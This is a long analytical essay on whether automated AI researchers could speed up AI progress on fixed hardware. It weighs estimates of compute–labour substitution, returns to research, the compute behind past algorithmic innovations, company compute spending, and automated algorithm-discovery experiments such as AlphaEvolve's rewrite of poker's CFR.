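Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to do its research at the lowest cost will buy more of whichever input becomes cheaper, and the strength of its response reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + a constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. At σ = 2.58, the company would use six times as much compute per researcher. At σ = 0, it would keep the same ratio, because extra compute would be useless without extra people.

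Across 27 yearly observations, compute per employee rose steeply as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimated σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour a very good substitute for compute.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, with an allowance for learning from smaller tests. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, so they treat the result as roughly zero, meaning that more labour adds nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

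The result reverses because the price of computation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose that over several years wages double, computation becomes 90% cheaper, and the main training run grows a hundredfold. Relative to wages, computation now costs a twentieth of what it did, so a company that spends a growing share of its budget on compute seems to be replacing people with something cheaper. But an experiment at 1% of the size of the main run now costs ten times as many dollars, or five times as much relative to wages. If people could easily do the work of such experiments, the company would have shifted money towards people. It shifted money towards compute instead, which suggests that it could not do without the experiments.

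The second estimate rests on very weak data, however. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a press report, which said that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, and it means that the same training figure appears on both sides of the second equation and cancels out. The estimate then depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices, so it can't reflect any real change in how many experiments the companies ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

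The ratio is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error of the same size every year would not affect either estimate of σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether this split has been stable.

Whitfill and Wu see arguments for both versions. The first uses better data, but they point out that if raw compute were the right input, taking training compute into account should not have changed the answer. That test is weaker than it sounds, because their figures for research compute are their figures for training compute divided by three. The second estimate is also less extreme than it looks. With the larger standard error from their simulation, 0.42, a 95% range would extend up to about 0.7. In the worked example,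 moving from the estimate to the top of that range changes the result from no speedup to a fourfold one.

### The argument from manufacturing

In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI concedes that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, but argues that inputs in other parts of the economy are often hard to substitute for one another. It cites a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch thinks a value that low would stall a software-only takeoff before efficiency had improved tenfold.

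Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, was not sure how Epoch reached the tenfold figure, so he reconstructed the argument from the ceiling on research speed. In his version, with equal weights, research could never go more than about six times faster than today, and diminishing returns would then slow it down. He had heard that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to σ from about 0.45 to 0.87. Across that range, the ceiling varies from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

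Davidson gives the most weight to reasons specific to AI research, such as the many ways of getting by with fewer or smaller experiments. A washing machine factory has no clear equivalent of running a smaller experiment. He also works backwards from the limit that each value of σ puts on how much AI progress can speed up. He finds it implausible that trillions of researchers, all far more intelligent than any person, would speed up progress less than tenfold if they arrived today and had to use existing chips. He doubts that the limit is below thirtyfold. He concludes that σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

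This argument depends on intuitions about a situation nobody has observed, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling. His other points are easier to assess:

- Studies of manufacturing typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital. A takeoff would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude. As the table above shows, very different values of σ look alike over a twofold change.
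- Substitution is easier in the long run, because companies redesign their production to use whatever is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of decades. This would work only if the reorganisation did not itself need many experiments.
- Manufacturing studies count workers and ignore how clever they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

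The last point conflicts with the manufacturing figure. If compute and labour have equal weights and σ is 0.71, no improvement in labour can speed up research more than 5.7 times, so a sixfold gain would be impossible. But guesses from eight people are weak evidence, and those people may have imagined the best researchers having as much compute as they wanted.

Davidson also argues that the difference between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 hardly matters early in a takeoff and becomes important only once total research labour is around 100,000 times what people contribute. The formula supports this only loosely. With 1,000 times the labour, research would go about 10 times faster at σ = 0.83 and 32 times faster at σ = 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it would go about 20 and 316 times faster, respectively.

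The history of AI research is another argument against a low σ. The ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude. If the two were poor substitutes, the scarcer one should have become a hard limit by now, and adding more of the other should have stopped helping. Neither has happened. This argument is weaker if the essential input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because that number has not grown the way raw compute has. The ratio has also moved towards more compute per researcher, whereas a takeoff would move it towards less.

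### Are the returns to research high enough?

Even if labour can replace compute, a takeoff still needs a high enough *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three fields by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in published papers. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty.

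Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists some of these figures alongside an earlier estimate for computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals, except the chess range, which is Tadepalli's 95% interval, calculated from a standard error of 0.15.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
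| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used reinforcement learning, but Ho and Whitfill give no separate figure for game programs trained this way, and their estimate for reinforcement learning is the least certain of the three. Chess is the only game in the comparison, and its central estimate is below 1. If that is right, fully automating the work of chess programmers would produce a burst of progress that then slowed, even with unlimited compute for testing. The chess figure fits Stockfish's reliance on huge numbers of tests to find small gains. But chess programming is an old field that found its largest improvements long ago, and a younger field might have higher returns.

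Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, but a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that contributed much to this idea. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on larger machines. If so, *r* would be lower on fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher.

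Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. They used OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since late 2022, expressed as growth in natural logarithms per year. Efficiency grew by about 1.1, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. With a weight of 0.67 on compute, *r* comes to

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This figure is from a period when compute and labour both grew. In a software-only takeoff, only labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill estimate that even at σ = 1 this would cut *r* to about a third of its value, because labour has only a third of the weight. The central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the other central estimates would also be below 1.

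Leaving out this adjustment changes the forecast greatly. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's three fields and assumed that nothing else would hold back progress. In their forecast, efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. If we cut the effect of labour to a third in the same calculation, each doubling instead takes about 46% longer than the one before. The two forecasts use the same historical estimates and differ only in whether a fixed supply of experiment compute reduces the value of extra researchers.

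### Two models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by asking how strong the feedback loop is now. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

1. The returns to research effort. They put this at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The increase in research effort when AI systems become more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models.
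3. The increase in capability when algorithms become more efficient, which they estimate at 6.5 on the same index.

The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that an AI model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, since people may overestimate their own gains and labour is only one input to research. They also expect the figure to rise as AI systems improve.

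A compute bottleneck would work against that rise. If experiment compute is hard to replace, each further point of capability will add less to research effort as automated labour becomes plentiful. The 9% figure describes the recent past, so it can't show whether this will happen. Cunningham and colleagues therefore still list σ among the quantities companies need to measure, and they regard Whitfill and Wu's estimates as inconclusive.

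Tadepalli divides AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much research they get done with a given amount of compute. He finds that both must improve fast enough for a takeoff. Suppose a company's AI systems can do nine tenths of its research tasks. Making them more efficient helps until the company is mostly waiting for people to finish the remaining tenth. If the systems instead learn to do more of the tasks but need as much compute for each one as before, the same chips have to cover more work, so each task gets less automated labour.

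Each part has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates growth of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms and divides it by growth of 0.86 in research labour to get 1.07. For capability, he uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. After allowing for the part of the trend that came from larger computers, he gets an *r* of 3.45.

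He then varied all the inputs 200,000 times within plausible ranges. Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and the efficiency value was the lower of the two in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of a takeoff, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. One of his four sources for this counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and puts their growth at 0.09 a year. If he used only that figure, the efficiency value would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07.

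Tadepalli's model does not address the sceptic's main objection. "Compute" in the model means the chips that run automated researchers. Experimental compute, he writes, "appears nowhere in the model", so the researchers never have to wait for a test to finish. If experiments were another essential input in short supply, the 49% could only fall. He also leaves out AI systems with better research judgement than the best people. Such systems might need fewer tests, so including them could raise the figure.

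### Fitting the games to the equation

Pluribus provides evidence about *A*, the quality of algorithms. Its method needed so little training compute that the algorithms for poker must have improved enormously. This could happen even with a low σ, because the ceiling limits how fast research can go, and slow research on a few computers can still produce an excellent algorithm. Pluribus doesn't show whether a hundred times as many people working on poker with the same machines would have found depth-limited search ten times sooner or hardly any sooner.

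The published compute total for OpenAI Five does not show a ceiling either, because it covers training, while *K* in the equation is experiment compute. To show one, OpenAI would have had to add many researchers without adding chips and find that the project went no faster.

A single project gives one value for compute, one for labour and one rate of progress, so for any σ, some value of θ will make the equation fit. A second project helps only if most other things stay the same, and they differed between Pluribus and OpenAI Five. Even the two Go programs, KataGo and ELF OpenGo, came from different teams with different amounts of earlier work to draw on.

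Fishtest comes closer to what is needed. Stockfish's rapid gains in its first year on Fishtest suggest that a lack of compute had been holding its developers back. But more developers may have joined at the same time, and σ depends on how the benefit of extra labour changes as compute becomes relatively scarce. Someone might be able to estimate σ from Fishtest's history if the number of active developers and the supply of volunteers' computers rose and fell at different times. They would have to compare both with the Elo gained in each period and allow for improvements becoming harder to find.

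The games might seem more useful for estimating *r*. Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8 after about 2,900 times less computing, which is 11.5 doublings of efficiency in two years. *r* would be as low as 1 only if cumulative research effort on poker programs had grown 2,900-fold in that time. If that effort had doubled, *r* would be 11.5. The same calculation for KataGo gives 5.6 doublings of efficiency over ELF OpenGo.

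These numbers come from famous breakthroughs, so they are far too high to be typical. A fair estimate for poker or Go would need the best program from each year over a long period and a count of everyone who worked on the problem, including those whose ideas failed.

Measuring σ would take an experiment. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomise both labour and compute between teams. They admit that this would be expensive, and mention that it would be cheaper to use AI labour in place of human labour, or to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

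The survey would be the easiest to carry out, but it could miss a ceiling. In the worked example, doubling the labour speeds up research by 38% at σ = 0.71 and by 41% at σ = 1, a difference no manager could detect. Detecting a ceiling requires a much larger change in labour, which is impractical with people but possible with automated researchers.

A game would suit such an experiment because it offers an exact score and fast tests. Groups of, say, one, ten and a hundred automated researchers could try to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed standard of play in Go, each with the same amount of experiment compute and time. The researchers themselves would need to run on separate chips, or the larger groups would use up their own experiment compute. If the largest group progressed ten times as fast as the single researcher, that would fit σ = 1 with equal weights, while a fourfold gain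 would suggest a ceiling not much above fourfold.

A fourfold gain could also mean that the researchers had duplicated one another's work. Adding a group with a hundred researchers and a hundred times the experiment compute would help check this. That group's research effort would rise a hundredfold whatever the value of σ, so any shortfall from a hundredfold gain would reflect duplication (λ). The rest of the gap between the groups would come from the shortage of compute.

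The result would depend on the game. In Hex, where results on small boards predict results on larger ones, researchers could keep shrinking their tests, and labour might replace compute quite well. In a game like Dota 2, where some questions arise only once a program is skilled, researchers might soon run out of useful things to test. Repeating the experiment in both kinds of game would show how much σ depends on the size of the smallest informative test. Applying the answer to AI companies would still require knowing how large that test has to be for a language model.

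## Must ideas for language models be tested near full scale?

Poker researchers could test most of their ideas in games small enough for a laptop. If language-model researchers can work similarly, a company could test a huge number of ideas on fixed hardware. But if an idea's benefit appears only in models close to the size of the company's largest, the company can run few useful tests, however many automated researchers it has. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ fell to roughly zero when they counted only experiments near full scale.

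A small test can make a good idea look bad or a bad idea look good. A company that adopts a bad idea will eventually see the disappointing results, but if it rejects a good one, it may never find out.

### What past innovations took to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He chose innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper.

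| Innovation | Year | What it does | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into fragments of words | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | The basic network design of most language models | 4 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Runs part of the Transformer faster | 6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance model size against amount of text | 1 × 10^23 |
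| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several fragments at once | 4 × 10^23 |

The Transformer, one of the most important ideas in the field, came from experiments of modest size. They ran on one machine with eight graphics processors, according to the Transformer paper, and used about a fifth as much compute as one of OpenAI's small Dota tests.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation. Most of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, for example by spreading a model across many chips. Researchers don't need to train a whole model to check that it still learns, because the mathematics guarantees the same result. They only need to run the new code briefly, though often on many chips.

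Among the other 27 innovations, the compute used for each grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computation became only about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so researchers were also spending more money.

Barnett asked whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to compute. He found that about half of the innovations he studied would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

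The recent entries in Barnett's list look less encouraging for research on small compute budgets. A cap of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed two thirds of the 36 innovations but only one of the eight from 2024. But the researchers behind those eight had plenty of compute and may have used more than they needed. Barnett expects that under a cap they would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

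Barnett's growth rate is also evidence against the view that experiments must grow in strict proportion to the main training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year. Over seven years at these rates, the compute behind a typical innovation would have fallen about thirtyfold relative to that of a training run. Even at the top of Barnett's interval, it would have fallen about fourfold.

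Barnett's total is incomplete evidence because he counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. He left out failed attempts, the earlier research behind each idea and most later tests on larger models. If Meta tested an idea on a large model before using it in Llama 3, his total would usually omit that test. It may therefore reflect the compute needed to propose an idea, but not the additional compute a company needs to gather enough evidence to rely on it.

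### How much past progress depended on scale

Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retested old ideas to find out which were responsible for this gain, and whether those ideas helped small models as much as large ones.

They began with ablations, replacing one modern component of a small Transformer at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the changes they tested, such as a better rule for adjusting the network during training, improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

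Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, together gave a gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. (In KataGo, the product of the separate gains was probably smaller than the combined gain.) Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

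They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

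Another improvement that depended on scale was a better way to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favoured larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level of compute.

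In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together contribute a factor of about 1,300, and all other improvements contribute a factor of about 2.6. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, on which the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the progress.

The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation from very small models, so a modest error in the measured trend would change it a lot. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed its gap with the Transformer. The reconstruction still falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better training data could explain part of that difference, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. The exact share is uncertain, but the gap between LSTMs and Transformers was already growing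 within the range they tested.

Scale dependence can also make progress look faster than it is. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of models with the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency seems to rise by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The apparent growth comes from adding compute to an existing design, so it would stop on fixed hardware. Forecasts that project past efficiency gains into a software-only takeoff may therefore be too high.

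### Why small hardware can hide a good idea

Let f(C) be the advantage of a new method over an old one, so that the new method needs only C/f(C) FLOP to match what the old one achieves with C. If the advantage does not depend on scale, f is the same number everywhere and one small test will reveal it. Suppose instead that

f(C) = 0.8 × (C/10^16)^0.2

At 10^16 FLOP, f is 0.8, so the new method is worse than the old one and a researcher would probably reject it. At 10^22 FLOP, f is about 12.7, which would make the new method one of the best ideas in years. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such ideas may exist, and that a limit on compute would make them harder to discover as well as harder to use.

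Testing at several sizes would help researchers spot methods that improve with scale. In this example, the advantage rises from 0.8 at 10^16 FLOP to about 1.3 at 10^17 and 2.0 at 10^18. The three tests together use 111 times as much compute as the smallest one, but only about a ten-thousandth of 10^22 FLOP. However, researchers would have to run the larger tests on ideas that had just failed the smallest one, and most of those ideas really are bad.

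A trend can also change beyond the tested range. Kaplan's rule was almost as good as the Chinchilla rule for models of the size Kaplan and colleagues had trained, and the two rules diverged only for larger models. Later researchers attributed the error partly to the models' small size and partly to avoidable choices, such as not counting some of the parameters. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule used about 2,600 times as much compute as those in the Transformer paper.

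The Transformer is a more hopeful example because it already beat the LSTM in small models. A small test would have underestimated its advantage but still shown that it was better. A company choosing which ideas to pursue mainly needs to rank them correctly, and a small test can do that even when its estimate of the gain is wrong. Nobody knows how many good ideas resemble the Transformer and how many start out worse than the methods they could replace, because researchers rarely publish or retest the ideas they reject.

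Even a company that could identify good ideas without testing them might not be able to use them all. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms improve an AI system only if the company has enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers might then produce many excellent algorithms that don't help until the company buys more chips. But today's companies already have far more compute than the developers of the Transformer had, and some undiscovered ideas may work with the compute these companies have now.

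### How companies divide their compute

AI companies' spending gives some idea of how much experimenting they think they need. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to final training runs.

The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It combined the two categories because it didn't know how OpenAI had divided spending between them. Whitfill and Wu's 1:3 ratio of research to training spending matches the reported totals, but Epoch AI's estimate implies that most of the "training" money wasn't spent on final runs.

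Epoch AI then estimated the cost of each final run separately. The largest cost was for GPT-4.5, whose final run Epoch thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, most of the total for all the released models.

In 2026 two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares to the public and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these figures to make the same comparison:

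| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are uncertain, especially MiniMax's, which falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. They also measure spending. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

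Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai, which are behind the frontier, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they still need to test even though they can learn from others. Companies in their position might need fewer experiments than those at the frontier because they can copy what works. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

Anthropic's IPO filing gives newer figures but does not separate experiments from final runs. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and its own use of Claude, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

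OpenAI's share of compute for final runs, a tenth, is somewhat lower than the shares for Dota 2 and Libratus, which were both roughly a fifth. In all three cases, finding out what to do took several times as much compute as doing it. A company in OpenAI's position couldn't gain much by giving up final runs, since moving that compute to experiments would increase the experiment budget by only a ninth.

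These shares don't show how large the experiments were, because a company that ran many small tests could divide its spending the same way as one that ran a few large ones. If OpenAI had spent all of the other $4.5 billion on tests, it could have run about 1,200 that each cost 1% of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, or 120 that each cost 10%. The true number is lower, because the same money also paid for artificial training data and for models that OpenAI never released.

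### The case for small tests, and Lambert's doubts

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed because each side has a plausible argument. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, and the gap between the two widens as frontier models grow. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and more research might improve their methods. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could also favour approaches that need less compute, or look for improvements that need no experiments.

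They cite the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and the Chinchilla study as evidence that extrapolation works. Gundlach and colleagues use the same two studies to show how extrapolation can fail. Both readings are reasonable, because Kaplan and colleagues correctly found that prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows but were wrong about the best way to use the compute. Forecasting the performance of an existing method, as Jones did in Hex, seems to be easier than choosing between methods.

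Small tests have also worked well for many ordinary improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues removed a group of improvements introduced after 2017, the effect on efficiency was about the same at every size they tried. Automated researchers could probably find more improvements of this kind with little compute. But each improvement in the study raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. A takeoff that relied only on such ideas would need a great many of them.

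Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, is more sceptical. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he predicts that AI systems will become central to AI research without setting off a runaway acceleration. He expects that 10,000 AI agents working on one problem would produce many similar ideas, and that the intuition of the best few researchers and "time to run experiments" would ultimately limit progress. Full automation would by definition remove the need for human intuition, but experiments would still take time and chips.

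Lambert also doubts that a small test measures the right thing. An automated researcher can try thousands of changes to reduce a small model's prediction error, but a model with lower error is not always more useful. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. Experiments would then take more compute, because researchers would have to check many abilities in a nearly finished model. OpenAI had a similar experience with Dota 2, where some questions arose only once the program played well.

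He expects most early gains from AI agents to come from narrow improvements that use less than $1 million of compute a day. One million dollars is about 7% of OpenAI's daily spending on research and development compute in 2024. He thinks companies are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars of compute for experiments on whole models, because people compete for that compute and want to decide how to use it. His reasoning is based on how companies behave now, and a company that trusted its automated researchers could choose differently.

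Lambert offers no measurements, and he accepts that AI agents will help companies run more and larger experiments by improving their software. He therefore gives reasons to expect a compute bottleneck but doesn't show how severe it would be.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and testing how well ideas carry over from small training runs to large ones. If groups given a tenth of the usual budget found nearly as many improvements, and the improvements still worked in large models, experiment compute would be a weak limit. Testing in large models is essential because a group with a small budget might find just as many improvements, but ones that work only at small scale.

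Gundlach and colleagues have since carried out part of the second proposal by measuring old ideas at several sizes. But they studied ideas that had already succeeded, and they knew in advance that the Transformer was worth close study. An automated researcher would face a long list of new ideas, most of them bad.

A better test would start with such a list. Researchers could try 100 new ideas at 10^19 FLOP each, then repeat all of them at 10^21 FLOP, including the ones that had failed. Comparing the two rankings would show how many of the best ideas the small tests had missed. The whole study would use about 10^23 FLOP. If an H100 ran at a quarter of its full speed and cost $2 an hour, the study would cost roughly $225,000, which a well-funded university group could afford.

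Even the larger tests would be tiny compared with frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, 10,000 times as much as one of these tests. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether an idea works at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

Those companies may already have much of the evidence in their records of past experiments. Barnett suggests interviewing AI researchers about how much compute their published results leave out, including compute used on failed experiments. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how far compute and other bottlenecks hold back their progress, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The most useful addition would be each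 idea's results at every scale the company tested, which would show how often small tests gave the wrong answer.

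## What have automated AI researchers found on a fixed compute budget?

Several groups have given AI systems a research problem, a way to score the answers and a supply of compute. The systems have improved on human work mainly on problems where a test takes seconds or minutes and adjusting or recombining known methods still helps. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, AI agents used a lot of compute on experiments and found only small improvements, while leading human contributors found many more with little compute. In experiments this small, a lack of ideas seems to have limited progress more than a lack of compute.

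### Rewriting the poker algorithm

The closest test of the poker analogy starts from the same algorithm. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, set out to improve counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the self-play method behind Libratus and Pluribus. They used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs:

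1. The search starts with CFR+, a variant of the algorithm that people designed.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its collection, favouring those with good scores, and a language model edits the code to reduce exploitability.
3. The new program runs for 1,000 rounds on four small games. The less exploitable its final strategies are, the better its score.
4. Programs that work join the collection, and the loop repeats.

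The language model could change how the algorithm adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages strategies over time. The four games were three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel (a card game of secret bids) and Liar's Dice (a bluffing game). Li and colleagues then ran the best program on 14 other games, including larger versions of these four. The program had lower exploitability than seven human designs on 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three on the rest.

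They removed five of the features one at a time to see which mattered. The table converts their log-scale scores into the typical increase in exploitability.

| Feature removed | Increase on the four training games | Increase on the other games |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before averaging | About 180,000 times | About 100 times |
| Fast forgetting of negative regrets | About 16,000 times | About 12 times |
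| Prediction of the next result | About 11 million times | About 8 times |
| Boosting of new regrets | About 9 times | About 1.6 times |
| Tracking of how much regrets fluctuate | About 7 times | About 1.07 times |

The delay means that the final average ignores the first 500 rounds. Like Linear CFR, this limits the influence of early random play.

Forgetting negative regrets quickly gives actions that did badly a new chance. At round 100, a positive regret keeps 99.9% of its size into the next round, while a negative one keeps only 39%. After eight rounds, a regret of −1,000 would shrink to a magnitude below 1 if nothing were added to it.

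The program predicts that the next result will partly repeat the latest one. It also takes regrets to the power of 1.5, which favours the better actions. With regrets of 3 for calling and 1 for raising, ordinary CFR calls 75% of the time. The exponent alone would increase that to 84%.

Brown and Sandholm had already published a version of CFR that discounts positive and negative regrets differently, and other researchers had added prediction. AlphaEvolve found a strong combination of these ideas, with more extreme settings, that people had missed despite years of work on the algorithm.

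Li and colleagues wrote a simpler program that kept only the delay, the forgetting and the prediction. Its exploitability was about six times higher than the original program's on the four games that the search used for scoring, but about a quarter lower on the others. The search had therefore fitted the extra features to those four games, and people had to decide which parts to keep.

Li and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to a method that, like AlphaStar's league, trains against a growing population of strategies. Each round, the method assigns each strategy a weight, computes the best reply to the weighted mixture and adds that reply to the population. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule for choosing the weights, and its version had the lowest exploitability on 12 of the 18 games. A simpler version again did slightly better on games outside the training set.

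Li and colleagues don't say in the main text how many programs AlphaEvolve tried or how much compute it used. Individual tests must have been small, because all the games have fewer than 350,000 distinguishable situations. The researchers ran the search only once for each method, and more compute would have let them repeat it to see whether it led to the same ideas. But trying more programs on the same four games could have made the overfitting worse. A wider range of test games would probably have helped more.

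The main limitation of the poker analogy is that AlphaEvolve could change only the three rules for handling regrets. Most of Pluribus's compute savings came from depth-limited search, which no edit to those rules could have produced. Li and colleagues also leave open whether their algorithms would work as well in much larger games, such as full Texas hold'em. A delay of 500 rounds may suit runs of 1,000 rounds particularly well.

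### A learning rule from large-scale search

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 with PPO, a learning rule that people had designed. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) describes a learning rule discovered by a large-scale automated search.

One of the resulting rules, Disco57, outscored earlier human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also worked on games not used in the search, including NetHack, a complex dungeon game. A second rule, Disco103, came from a search over more varied environments and did even better.

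The search also produced something that looks like insight. Disco57 and related rules make predictions that no person specified, and Oh and colleagues found that these predictions pick out important events in the near future, such as large rewards. But they got a better rule by searching over more environments, which takes more computation. They expect automated methods that scale with data and compute to lead the design of such algorithms. Design done this way would still need chips, even though it would no longer need human ideas.

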